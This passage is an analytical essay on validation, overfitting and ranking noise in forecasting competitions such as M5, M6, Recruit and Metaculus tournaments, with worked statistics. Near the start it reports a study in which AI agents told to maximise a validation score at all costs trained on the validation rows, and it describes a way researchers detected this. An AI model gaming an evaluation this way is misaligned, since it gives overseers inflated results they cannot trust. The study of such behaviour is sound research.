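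Forecasters can make the same mistake as the agents by moving their folds between experiments. In the retailer's invented error grid, days 917 to 944 were harder for every model than days 889 to 916. An analyst who scored an old model on the later days and a new one on the earlier days could credit the new model with an improvement that came entirely from easier days. Analysts should score every candidate on the same days with the same code.

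*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested whether agents overfit when they search for a long time against one validation set. On eight tasks with random splits, the agents ran for up to several hundred rounds, and their validation scores stayed close to their scores on hidden data. In a second experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the previous best, which is a stricter form of the Ladder. They did at least as well on the hidden data as agents that saw full scores, so an entrant may lose little by ignoring small changes in a score. On the five classification tasks, which had 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples, the gap between validation and hidden accuracy was at most 1.9 points.

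The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Some trained on the validation rows. In 38 of the 102 cases where an agent reached a new best validation score, that score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on hidden data. To detect this, they summarised each solution in at most 128 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had only the training data. The fresh agent failed to match the validation score in every one of the 38 overfitted cases, but in only 6 of the other 64. A forecasting team could try the same check by asking a colleague to rebuild a model from a short description without seeing the validation period.

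These safeguards don't help if the validation data come from the wrong period. *AgentGA* (2026) describes agents that chose solutions by their average score on five fixed random splits. For four runs, the researchers submitted the final solution and each of its earlier versions to Kaggle. In the two best runs, 20 of 31 steps from one version to the next moved up the leaderboard and 6 moved down. One of the two worst runs was on a contest whose test period began where the training period ended and lasted about three months. The researchers suggest that drawing validation rows at random from the same months as the training rows may have contributed to the mismatch between validation and leaderboard scores in that contest.

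## Case reports: forecasting competitions scored in phases

Records of many competitions show how often rankings change, but the reasons are usually specific to one contest, such as which weeks the public score covered or which inputs were available for later weeks.

### Grupo Bimbo (2016)

Grupo Bimbo, a Mexican bakery company, asked entrants to forecast weekly deliveries of each product to each shop. The labelled data covered seven weeks, so few that Bojer and Meldgaard left the contest out of their review. The test covered weeks 8 and 9, with no gap after the labelled data. The organisers announced that they had split the test by time, about half and half, but didn't say that week 8 was public and week 9 was private. An entrant could find this out by making the forecasts for one week deliberately bad and checking whether the public score changed.

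The latest known sales are from week 7, one week before week 8 and two weeks before week 9. A model that relies on the previous week's sales can score well on week 8, the public week, but it can't forecast week 9 unless the entrant fills in week 8's sales with forecasts.

Only week 9 counted, so the safest inputs were sales at least two weeks old. An entrant could also use the public week to test a two-week gap, by training on labels up to week 6 and forecasting week 8 without any week 7 data. This would worsen the public score and rank, but the forecast would be two weeks past the last label, as it would be for week 9. The final model could still train on week 7.

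With seven weeks of data, week 7 is the natural holdout. To match the final forecast exactly, the model should train on labels up to week 5. But inputs that are two weeks old don't exist for weeks 1 and 2, which leaves only weeks 3 to 5 for training, and any average computed for week 3 uses a single week of sales. Adding week 6 gives the model more rows, but its training labels are then a week more recent, relative to the week being predicted, than they will be in the final forecast.

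Delivery times cause the same problem in business. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry in the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, where entrants placed weekly orders that took two weeks to arrive and were charged for both shortages and unsold stock. Sales during those two weeks determined how much stock was left when an order arrived, so entrants couldn't ignore them, whereas Bimbo's entrants could ignore week 8. The winning entry used one model to forecast several weeks ahead and a separate rule to turn the forecasts into orders.

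### Wikipedia Web Traffic (2017)

This contest asked for forecasts of daily views for about 145,000 Wikipedia pages. The labelled data covered 970 days, and the forecasts covered days 12 to 42 after it ended, which left an 11-day gap. The winner, Artur Suilin, tried two ways of setting data aside for validation, which he explains in *How it works*.

The first, which he calls a side-by-side split, uses some pages for training and others for validation over the same dates, so the latest days remain available for training. But the validation error closely followed the training error and was almost unrelated to the error on future days, so he called the split useless for this problem. The likely reason is that the pages share dates. A model that has learnt from 100,000 pages how traffic moved in a particular month will do well on other pages in that month, but this doesn't help it predict the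 next month.

The second was a walk-forward split, which scores forecasts for the same pages on later days. Suilin illustrates its drawback with an example that has 300 days of history and forecasts the next 100. His network reads a stretch of days and learns to predict the stretch that follows.

| | Days read in training | Days predicted in training | Validation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
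| Model with a holdout | 1 to 100 | 101 to 200 | 201 to 300 | 301 to 400 |
| Final model | up to 200 | 201 to 300 | none | 301 to 400 |

He counts from the last day the network reads, which puts the forecast 200 days away with a holdout and 100 days away without one. Counted from the last training label, the distances are 100 days and zero. Either way the holdout adds 100 days, which he judged too great a drawback. He used the walk-forward split only to tune the model and then trained the final one on all the data, "without any validation".

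That left him with no way to decide when to stop training. Even with the walk-forward score, the best training step on past data was only weakly related to the best one for the future. He therefore saved ten versions of the network between training steps 10,500 and 11,500, when it was probably trained well enough but not yet overfitted. He did this from three random starting points and averaged the forecasts of all 30 versions. Each version also used a running average of the network's weights. His error on the leaderboard was about the same as in validation.

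The network's inputs also suited the gap. Besides recent traffic, it received the views from a quarter, half a year and a year before each day, all of which are available when forecasting 42 days ahead. With these inputs, the network gave acceptable results from only the last 60 to 90 days of traffic, whereas earlier versions needed 300 to 400.

An automated search over the network's settings found many combinations that did about equally well. To compare two combinations, the search program trained both from the same random starting points and ranked one higher only if it did better from every starting point. This is a paired comparison, which makes small differences easier to see.

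Neural networks took six of the top eight places in the final ranking. The eighth-place entrant used much simpler methods, mainly medians of recent views and a Kalman filter (which updates its estimate of the current level each day), and had an error around 6 per cent above Suilin's.

### Recruit Restaurant (2018)

Entrants in the Recruit contest had 478 days of labelled visit data for 821 Japanese restaurants and forecast the next 39 days, with no gap. The test period included Golden Week, a run of public holidays in late April and early May that changes when people eat out, and the labelled data included only one earlier Golden Week.

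Most leading teams validated on the last stretch of labelled data, but no holdout from that stretch can test a forecast of Golden Week. A fold from the same season a year earlier doesn't solve the problem, because moving everything back by 364 days leaves 114 labelled days for training. Unlike the final model, a model trained on those days would have to forecast Golden Week without having seen one. If the organisers split such a test by date, most of the holiday can also fall in one phase, and scores from the other phase then barely measure how well a model forecasts it.

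Some entrants dealt with this by relabelling each holiday as a Saturday, the day before as a Friday and the day after as a Monday, so that the model could use what it had learnt from ordinary weekends. Bojer and Meldgaard report that several leading entrants tested the change after the contest and found that it generally gave a significant improvement. The winning team did not use it. The 25 best scores lay within about 2 per cent of each other, so such a change could have moved a team many places. An entrant could have tried it beforehand on the other public holidays in the data, which is a better test than a holdout with no holidays.

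Favorita, the grocery contest that finished a few weeks before, had 55 months of data and a horizon of only 16 days. Its winner dropped most of the history because doing so improved the holdout scores, and trained on the latest one, three or five months. That worked well for a 16-day forecast. In Recruit, the same decision would have removed the only Golden Week from the training data, and a holdout from an ordinary month would not have revealed the problem.

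The Favorita winner had also trained a separate model for each day ahead, so that each could learn which inputs were still useful that far out. Several Recruit entrants copied the idea. The 11th-placed entrant instead trained one model per week, six in total. Since other leading entrants used a single model for all 39 days, Bojer and Meldgaard suspect the gain from separate models was small.

### M5 (2020)

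The M5 contest most closely resembles the retailer's. Entrants forecast daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), written by the organisers, describes how the contest ran.

| | Labelled days | Days to forecast | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to May | 1 to 1,913 | 1,914 to 1,941 | public leaderboard, five submissions a day |
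| June | 1 to 1,941 | 1,942 to 1,969 | none |

On 1 June the organisers released the true sales for the public phase, and entrants could retrain on them. Only their forecasts for the private phase counted for the ranking. Each phase began the day after the last day of labelled data and lasted 28 days, so entrants forecast equally far ahead in both. The forecast horizon therefore can't explain any disagreement between the two phases.

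#### How the leading teams validated

| Place | Data used for validation |
|---|---|
| 1st | last four 28-day windows |
| 2nd | last four 28-day windows |
| 3rd | last fourteen 28-day windows |
| 4th | last five 28-day windows |
| 5th | a random sample of 500 days |

The third-placed team scored its networks on fourteen windows covering 392 days, which included the same weeks of the previous year. The fifth-placed entrant validated on random days, ignoring time order, and still finished less than 1 per cent behind the third-placed team.

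Makridakis and colleagues conclude that good validation was critical, and their main evidence is how many teams picked the wrong submission. Of 5,507 teams, 415 beat the organisers' best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing (a weighted average of past sales that favours recent days). If each team had been judged by its best submission, 672 would have beaten it. So 257 teams had made a forecast that beat the benchmark but chose a worse one, "probably due to misleading validation scores".

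Misleading scores were probably part of the cause, but the comparison overstates the problem. The best of several submissions, picked once the answers are known, will beat the one a sensible rule would have picked beforehand. Also, 2,939 teams submitted nothing after the public phase. Kaggle entered the submission with the best public score for any team that made no choice, so some entries did not reflect a team's decision.

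#### The same models in five periods

The organisers' results cover one final period. *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition* (Ma and Fildes, 2021) reports scores for several models of the kind that leading teams used, on five successive 28-day periods, the last two being the public and private phases. All three models in the table use LightGBM. The first forecasts one day ahead and uses each forecast as an input for the next day. The second forecasts all 28 days directly, without inputs from the most recent days. The third forecasts the total for each department in each store and divides it among the products. Lower scores are better.

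| Days scored | Day by day | Direct | By department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,830 to 1,857 | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| 1,858 to 1,885 | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.631 |
| 1,886 to 1,913 | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.509 |
| 1,914 to 1,941 (public) | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.576 |
| 1,942 to 1,969 (private) | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.567 |

The day-by-day model was far ahead in the public phase but last of the three in the private phase. An entrant who chose it for its public score would have finished with 0.660, barely better than the benchmark's 0.67, and placed somewhere between 250th and 415th. Averaged over the four periods before the private phase, the day-by-day model scored 0.60, the direct model 0.63 and the department model 0.56. An entrant who chose by that average instead of the public score alone would have picked the department model, scored 0.567 and finished in about 35th place.

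The direct model had the worst average of the three, yet its private score of 0.510 would have beaten the winner's 0.520. No validation scheme based on these four periods would have favoured the direct model. Ma and Fildes say this inconsistency makes the final rankings "somewhat of a lottery".

The fourth-placed team had the same experience. It used a version of the direct model, which scored 0.630, 0.656, 0.509 and 0.613 in the four earlier periods and 0.535 in the last. The team was very surprised to place so high.

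The scores swing this much because M5 scored forecasts at 12 levels, from each product in each store up to total sales, and weighted every level equally. The nine most aggregated levels contain only 154 of the 42,840 series but make up three-quarters of the score. On total sales, the day-by-day model's error rose from 0.213 in the public phase to 0.537 in the private phase, while the direct model's fell from 0.565 to 0.188. On single products in single stores, the three models' errors stayed between 0.81 and 0.89, and the day-by-day model had the lowest error in every period.

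Ma and Fildes trace the difference to errors that products have in common. If a model forecasts slightly too high for most products on the same days, the small errors add up in the total. The correlation between products' errors changed from period to period, and the training procedure did not account for it because it minimised the error on each product separately. A score on tens of thousands of series can therefore depend mostly on whether the model got the overall level of sales right in one month.

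#### Why the winner combined models

The winner, a student named YeonJun Im, looked at both the average and the spread of each model's errors across his four windows. His day-by-day models were more accurate on average but less stable than his direct models, so he averaged the forecasts from both kinds. Ma and Fildes reran his code on the same five periods. The middle column below shows their average score over the four periods before the private phase.

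| Model, and the data each copy trained on | Four earlier periods | Private phase |
|---|---|---|
| Day by day, one store | 0.606 | 0.667 |
| Day by day, one category in a store | 0.588 | 0.579 |
| Day by day, one department in a store | 0.584 | 0.548 |
| Direct, one store | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Direct, one category in a store | 0.732 | 0.547 |
| Direct, one department in a store | 0.770 | 0.599 |
| Equal average of all six | 0.600 | 0.518 |

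An entrant who kept only the models with the best average score would have dropped all three direct models, two of which were the best single models in the private phase. Averaging all six models equally protected against that risk. The equal average was slightly worse than the best day-by-day models over the four earlier periods, but better than all six of its parts in the private phase. The result could have gone the other way, as it did in the public phase, where the average scored 0.634, worse than any of the three day-by-day models.

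Results from these five periods support the choice of method more strongly than the exact ranking. Global LightGBM models beat Ma and Fildes' simpler regressions on single products in every period, and the 50 best M5 teams all beat the benchmark by more than 14 per cent. But only 0.056 separated first place from fiftieth. The day-by-day model went from 0.175 ahead of the direct model in the public phase to 0.150 behind it in the private phase, a swing almost six times the gap between first and fiftieth place.

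### The Zindi hydropower contest (2025)

A test can also be split into public and private parts by what is being forecast instead of by date. The IBM SkillsBuild Hydropower Climate Optimisation Challenge ran on the African competition platform Zindi in March and April 2025 and had 462 active participants. Entrants forecast energy use by consumer device, and the public score covered only three of the devices.

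After the private scores came out, EL_YOUNES complained in *Congratulations, everyone!* (2025) that tuning for those three devices had made the final results worse. The last known value, or a moving average, could do better on the private leaderboard than more complex models. With the same model, inputs and validation, training without weeks 39 to 41 gave a top public score, while training only on those weeks gave the best private score and the worst public one.

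Another entrant, rafael_zimmermann, defended the split in reply. He argued that changes in behaviour are normal in time series and that a model whose rank depends on three weeks of training data is probably overfitted to those weeks. He added that the contest's squared-error measure penalises outliers heavily, which makes any ranking unstable.

Both have a point. Three devices are a very small effective sample, however many hours of data each one supplies, so a public score on them can't show which model is best for the others. But entrants knew there were only three and had labelled data for more, so they could have scored a late holdout one device at a time. If leaving out weeks 39 to 41 helped some devices and hurt others, that was reason enough to ignore a better public score. It was harder to know in advance that the three weeks would suit the private devices so well. EL_YOUNES picked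 those weeks with the private scores visible, so the weeks' advantage is probably exaggerated in the same way as the score of the best of many submissions.

### Walmart Store Sales (2014), where the leader stayed first

The leader on the public leaderboard does sometimes win. In Walmart's first Kaggle contest, entrants were given 143 weeks of sales by store and department and had to forecast the next 39 weeks. The review *Learnings from Kaggle Forecasting Competitions* notes that the winner was first on both the public and private leaderboards, and takes this as a sign that the win was not luck.

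These series were easier to forecast in that department totals are smoother than sales of single products and follow much the same pattern every year. All top eight entrants shifted past data so that holidays lined up from one year to the next. The third-placed entrant did little more than average the two closest weeks from the previous year and adjust them for growth and warm weather, and came within 4 per cent of the winner. The winner gained an advantage by learning the seasonal pattern from all stores together and removing noise from each series before forecasting it. One model from his combination would have won on its own. Where last year's pattern holds, a method that captures it well can be best in both the early and late weeks.

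The other five contests had less of this kind of stability, or too little history to find it. A single stable ranking can't show how often public leaders of seasonal contests keep their lead.

### What winners' accounts leave out

Most of what we know about validation in these contests comes from people who did well. The M5 organisers wrote to the 50 best teams and obtained descriptions of 17 methods, including those posted publicly. Their finding that the vast majority of the top 50 validated on at least the last four windows is therefore based on about a third of those teams. They also chose to study methods that worked, which they considered safer than explaining why others failed.

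As with the six earlier Kaggle contests, there is no comparison with lower-ranked teams. Suppose 70 per cent of the 17 teams validated on recent windows. If 70 per cent of all 5,507 teams did the same, the scheme gave no advantage, but if only 20 per cent did, it may have given a large one. Nobody collected the figure for all teams. It is also unclear whether averaging 30 networks gave Suilin an advantage, because an entrant who did the same and finished 600th had little reason to write about it.

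Bojer and Meldgaard think it unlikely that users of some methods are less willing to share than others. Even if they are right, the bias towards successful entrants remains. They suggest that Kaggle could ask every entrant a few questions about methods when they submit their final forecasts. Collecting the answers before the private scores appear would also avoid the hindsight that affects later accounts. For example, an entrant who ignored the public leaderboard might call that discipline after winning but a mistake after losing.

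The private phase covers only one of many possible test periods. Ma and Fildes recommend that organisers score forecasts on several successive periods, which would reward methods that do well in all of them. In their own five periods, the department model beat the winner's combination four times, once by only 0.001. If the two were equally good and the periods independent, the department model would win at least four of the five about 19 per cent of the time, so five periods are too few to say which is better.

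## Forecasts scored live as the future arrives

Most of the contests described so far hid outcomes that had already happened. In a live contest, entrants submit their forecasts before the outcomes exist, and the organisers score them as the true values arrive, often over several rounds. *Self Organizing Supply Chains for Micro-Prediction* (2019), which describes a system that sends each new data point to competing programs, argues for this design. In a historical contest on time series, almost any choice of training data brings either leakage or staleness. Live data remove the leakage, and entrants can legitimately search for outside data as part of the task. For example, an entrant in a contest on past sales could look up the actual weather for days 1,029 to 1,084, but in a live version could find only a weather forecast, as the retailer would.

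Entrants also can't tune to a final test that doesn't exist yet. Zindi's *agriBORA Commodity Price Forecasting Challenge* (2025), on Kenyan maize prices, based its final ranking on prices from the last weeks of the contest and used the public leaderboard only as a placeholder.

Live scoring doesn't stop entrants from overfitting their own validation data, and conditions can change after they commit. But it does expose failures that a backtest hides. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single faulty forecast badly hurt one team's average. Another team missed 39 submissions, and its error was almost three times the winner's. Teams that missed more than five submissions received no final rank.

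### Trading strategies after the backtest

The company Quantopian ran a website where the public could write trading strategies and backtest them, which means simulating them on historical prices. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 strategies with their performance on at least six months of later data.

The usual summary of a backtest is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in later performance. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak were better predictors. Machine-learning models that combined many features of each backtest explained 17 per cent of the variation among strategies they had not been trained on. The more backtests an author had run on a strategy, the larger the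 gap between its backtest and later results.

Six months of returns are a noisy measure of a strategy. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, or 1.4 for half a year. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 1, even perfect knowledge of them would explain only 1/(1 + 2), or a third, of the variation in six-month ratios. Noise therefore accounts for part of the poor result, but the 2.5 per cent explained is still far below a third. The overfitting is also consistent with Roelofs and colleagues finding little of it in large classification contests, because their scores came from thousands of nearly independent rows, whereas a few years of prices contain much less information.

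The winner of Quantopian's first contest described an extreme case in a discussion of the study. The entrant had searched the web for lists of shares that had done well during the backtest period, bought those, and tuned one setting to reduce losses in the backtest. The strategy did very well in the single month of live scoring, then failed as the market declined. The entrant could not benefit directly from hindsight during live scoring, but one month was too short to reveal the strategy's weakness.

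Wiecki advises users to run fewer backtests and to keep the latest six months untouched until one final run. Quantopian required at least six months of later data, which Wiecki calls "rather arbitrary". By the same approximation, a strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs nearly four years of results before its expected ratio is 1.96 standard errors above zero.

### Kaggle's market contests

Kaggle runs some market contests in two phases. Entrants develop models during a training phase, and Kaggle then scores the submitted models on new market data. *Kaggle Chronicles* reports an unusually large difference between public and private scores for one of these contests, on the prices of hundreds of Nasdaq shares.

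Contests run with the trading firms Jane Street and Hull Tactical had live phases of several months. The contest calendar clist.by dates the Jane Street contest to July 2025 and the Hull Tactical contest to June 2026. Jane Street warned entrants in its Kaggle contest, *Jane Street Real-Time Market Data Forecasting*, that market data can be non-stationary and fat-tailed, meaning extreme values are common. A few extreme days can therefore reorder a ranking.

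The goal in *Hull Tactical* was to beat the S&P 500 share index while keeping volatility to at most 120 per cent of the index's. Entrants submitted programs that had to run without internet access. This test is stricter than one in which people can revise their methods each month, because the programs must handle drift without human revision.

A six-month live phase is too short to separate closely matched strategies. If the daily returns of two entries have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their annual Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 1.4 × √(2 × 0.1), or 0.63. One entry would have to lead by more than 1.2 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Two entries on the same index can easily be closer than that and still finish many places apart on the leaderboard.

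### M6: twelve rounds in a year

The M6 contest started in March 2022 and ran for twelve rounds of four weeks. In each round, teams estimated the probability that each of 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds would rank in each fifth by return. They also chose how much to invest in each asset. The forecasting benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20 per cent, and the investment benchmark put equal amounts into all 100 assets. *The M6 forecasting competition* reports results for the 163 teams that entered at the start.

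| | Forecasts | Investments |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that beat the benchmark over the year | 38 | 47 |
| Teams that beat it in all 12 rounds | 3 | 0 |
| Most rounds won by any team | 12 | 11 |

Chance explains the investment column much better than the forecasting column. A team with an even chance of beating the benchmark in each round would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning all twelve. Among 163 such teams, the expected number with a perfect record is 0.04, so the three in the forecasting column are good evidence of forecasting skill. The expected number with at least eleven wins is 0.5, so the one in the investment column is unremarkable.

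No team's forecasts beat the benchmark by more than 2.5 per cent over the year. Some of that gain may not have required predicting which prices would rise. A bond fund whose price moves little seldom lands in the top or bottom fifth of returns, so a team could beat equal probabilities by knowing which assets move most. That could help explain why forecasting and investment scores had a correlation of only 0.04.

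The organisers also rebuilt the portfolios of the ten best investors from the forecasts those teams had submitted. The rebuilt portfolios returned 5.2 per cent on average, compared with 32.0 per cent for the originals. The organisers concluded that luck may have helped these teams and that there was little evidence of superior insight. The test isn't conclusive, because a team might have put its real views into its portfolio and little effort into its forecasts. The organisers also say that one year is too short to separate skill from luck, and that a contest of two to five years would be better.

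A longer contest would have its own problems, because teams stop updating their entries. By the twelfth round, only 27.9 per cent of teams were submitting anything new, and the organisers carried forward the old entries of the rest. Of the 163 teams, 39 submitted only once. All five forecasting winners updated their entries in every round, but across all teams the number of updates had little relation to performance.

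A long record does not rule out drift either. The organisers give the example of Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, which beat the S&P 500 by a wide margin from 1965 to 2002 but not from 2003 to 2022. Even a precise estimate of that advantage, made in 2002, would have been wrong for the next twenty years.

#### Luck and gambling for rank

Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether the teams' investment results could have come from equally good strategies. The standard test was useless with so many teams and so few days, because it found a difference in every simulation of 163 equally good teams. After recalibration, it gave a p-value of 0.926, so the results were compatible with equal skill, though a test on one year of returns can miss real differences.

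He then simulated a team that could predict returns well enough to earn almost double the market's risk-adjusted return. It finished in the top ten only 14.6 per cent of the time. It won 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for a team that picked its portfolio at random.

A simulated team with no ability to predict returns did better still, winning 1.9 per cent of the time, by choosing its bets to improve its rank. Most M6 teams mainly bet on prices rising. The simulated team bet on falls when it was behind, so that its results would differ from the leaders', and mostly copied the other teams when it was ahead. Its expected return was negative, and it often finished near the bottom. In the real contest, 24 of the 25 top-five places, counting the four quarters and the full year, went to teams that bet on rises less than the median team did. Live scoring doesn't prevent such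 gambling, so the winner of a contest with large prizes for the top few places may not be the best choice for someone who needs good returns every year.

#### Why rankings seem to settle

Ranks in M6 moved less as the year went on, which Staněk attributes to scores covering longer and longer periods. A new round's share of a team's running average fell from half in the second round to a twelfth in the twelfth.

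A ranking based on average scores can become stable even if it doesn't reflect skill. Suppose all teams are equally good and every round is independent. The average score after six rounds has a correlation of √(6/12), or 0.71, with the average after twelve, because the first six rounds are part of both. After nine rounds, the correlation is 0.87. Comparing scores from the first six rounds with scores from the last six is a better check, because that correlation is about zero when teams are equally skilled. A clearly positive correlation suggests either lasting skill or a lasting habit, such as always betting on rises in a rising market.

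### The Water Supply Forecast Rodeo: from past data to a live season

A contest run in stages shows whether success on past data carries over to live forecasts. DrivenData, a company that hosts data competitions, ran one for the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water in the western states. According to DrivenData's *Problem description*, entrants forecast total seasonal river flow at 26 sites. They gave three quantiles, the values that the flow should fall below 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the time.

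In the Hindcast Stage, entrants simulated forecasts for past years. The test years were the odd years from 2005 to 2023, so training data could come from years before and after a test year, as in blocked cross-validation. To limit leakage, DrivenData let entrants use predictor data only from the same water year as the forecast. After the stage ended, the organisers released the test years so that entrants could train their live models on them.

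In *Leaderboard public score*, an entrant called progin asked whether there would also be a private leaderboard. The organisers replied that there would not, and that entrants would instead submit their code for a separate evaluation. In the Forecast Stage, entrants predicted water supply during the winter and spring of 2024, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation announces winners of Water Supply Forecast Rodeo*.

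DrivenData's *Water Supply Forecast Rodeo* lists the winners of each stage.

| Place | Hindcast Stage | Forecast Stage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | rasyidstat | oshbocker | oshbocker |
| 2nd | ck-ua | ck-ua | ck-ua |
| 3rd | oshbocker | rasyidstat | rasyidstat |

The same three entrants took the top three places in both stages, with first and third swapped. If 20 equally good teams had competed in the live stage, the chance of those three taking the top places again would have been 1 in 1,140. M6's investors showed much less continuity. A likely reason for the difference is that river flow depends heavily on snow and rain that have already fallen, and this relation changes more slowly than market behaviour.

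The table is weaker evidence about accuracy alone, because expert panels judged the submissions and a clear report could have helped a team in both stages. The live stage also covered only one season. If forecast errors at any two sites had a correlation of 0.5, the 26 sites would count as 26/(1 + 25 × 0.5), or about two independent sites. The order of the top three could easily change in another year.

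### Models that may already know the outcome

Live scoring matters most for models pretrained on large collections of text or time series. In an ordinary backtest, the analyst cuts the training data at the forecast origin, but a pretrained model's weights may already contain information from the test period. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls this parametric leakage and notes that cleaning the dataset can't remove it.

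Suppose the retailer tests a pretrained time-series model on days 945 to 1,000. The developer never saw the retailer's sales but trained the model on other shops' sales up to day 980, so the model may have learnt the effects of a heatwave that hit every shop on day 960. Skipping days 917 to 944 doesn't prevent this. If the developer released the model on day 980 and hasn't changed it since, only the last 20 labelled days are a safe test.

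Language models can have the same advantage without having seen any sales figures. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to read a 2021 statement from the US Federal Reserve. If its training text included commentary from 2022, it can recall that inflation rose without inferring anything from the statement. One way to detect this is to compare versions of the same model trained up to successive dates and see whether accuracy improves on outcomes that could have been covered in the later versions' training text. Economic series are often too short for such tests. A single year has too few varied outcomes to show whether a model remembers individual quarters.

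#### Leaks in the questions and the search results

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the choice of test questions can reveal the answers, even if a model knows nothing after its training cutoff. Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed, and a model that knows the date of the test can infer "no". At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10 per cent in another were trivial for a similar reason. The paper recommends keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the date of the test.

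Questions that researchers write from news reports after the events have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers answered more than 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff date. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned prominent results about US politics, although the date gained that association only in 2021. Some pages had wrong dates, and search engines may rank old pages using what people later found important. Filtering out pages that mention later events doesn't fix the ranking.

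Forecasters also cannot rely on the training cutoff that a developer reports. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents the next month. When Paleka and colleagues stated in the prompt that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They acknowledge that this might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. They recommend leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the test events, or testing only on events after the model's release.

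#### What live benchmarks still leave open

Live benchmarks avoid these leaks by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. *Futurex Online* includes questions that resolved between 19 and 25 August 2026, one of them on a company's quarterly revenue. Such short horizons give quick feedback but little evidence of accuracy 84 days ahead.

Models can still copy people's forecasts from prediction markets, as Paleka and colleagues point out, so matching human accuracy doesn't prove independent forecasting ability. A model can also gamble, as M6 teams could. If many questions depend on one election that either candidate is equally likely to win, a forecaster can answer them all as if one candidate will win. This gives an excellent score half the time, because the answers tend to be right or wrong together.

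Comparisons with human forecasters also go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate their performance statistically. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, and the results may shift as more questions resolve.

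### A lead of 0.26 points

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a series of live tournaments called FutureEval. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but about 20 points a year before that. For the second quarter of 2025, *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) found a clear lead for the professionals (p = 0.00001).

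Results from the spring 2026 tournament give an idea of how much data it would take to confirm a lead of 0.26. Metaculus reports that the tournament had 297 scored questions, that the ten best bots had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, and that their confidence intervals were about 8.5 points wide on average. If these are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the standard deviation of the score on a single question is about 37.

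If the difference between the two teams varies as much from question to question, a 20-point lead would reach 1.96 standard errors after about 14 questions, while a lead of 0.26 would need about 80,000. If the difference varied only half as much, the smaller lead would still need 20,000 questions, far more than any season has, so for practical purposes the two teams were equally accurate.

The ranking of the bots was also uncertain. If their errors were independent, the 5.7 points between first and tenth place would be 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same language model with different search setups, and noise could explain the differences in their scores.

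The Metaculus Cup, another Metaculus contest, uses only about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a season in which people took the top two places and an AI system came third. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two in September 2026. With so few questions, that change in ranking is weaker evidence of progress than the fall in the gap from 20 points to nearly zero.

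### How many rounds a ranking needs

The number of rounds needed to tell which of two forecasters is better depends on the size of the lead relative to how much the difference between their scores varies from round to round. The table gives the chance that the better forecaster is ahead after a given number of independent rounds. Leads are in standard deviations of the single-round difference, which is assumed to be normally distributed.

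| Rounds of four weeks | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.5 | Lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 84% | 98% |
| 12 (about a year) | 76% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 26 (two years) | 85% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 65 (five years) | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

One year is therefore long enough to detect a large lead, but a small lead takes about five years, the upper end of what the M6 organisers wanted. Correlation between rounds increases the time needed. If the correlation is 1/3 between neighbouring rounds and shrinks by a factor of three with each further round, the effective sample size is half the number of rounds. Twelve rounds then count as six, and a forecaster with a lead of 0.5 is ahead 89 per cent of the time.

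Picking a winner from a large field takes more rounds than comparing two forecasters. Suppose one team has a lead of 0.5 over each of 99 equally good rivals, and all the teams' errors are independent. After 12 rounds it beats any particular rival 96 per cent of the time, but it finishes first only about 48 per cent of the time, because at least one of the 99 is often lucky enough to beat it. After 26 rounds it finishes first about 84 per cent of the time.

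Issuing forecasts more often doesn't help much if the scored periods overlap. The retailer could issue an eight-week forecast every week and collect 52 scores a year, but forecasts issued a week apart share seven of their eight scored weeks. If errors in different weeks are independent and each week's error is the same in every forecast that covers it, scores k weeks apart have a correlation of (8 − k)/8. These correlations add up to 3.5, so the effective sample size is 52/(1 + 2 × 3.5) = 6.5, which is the number of separate eight-week periods in a year.
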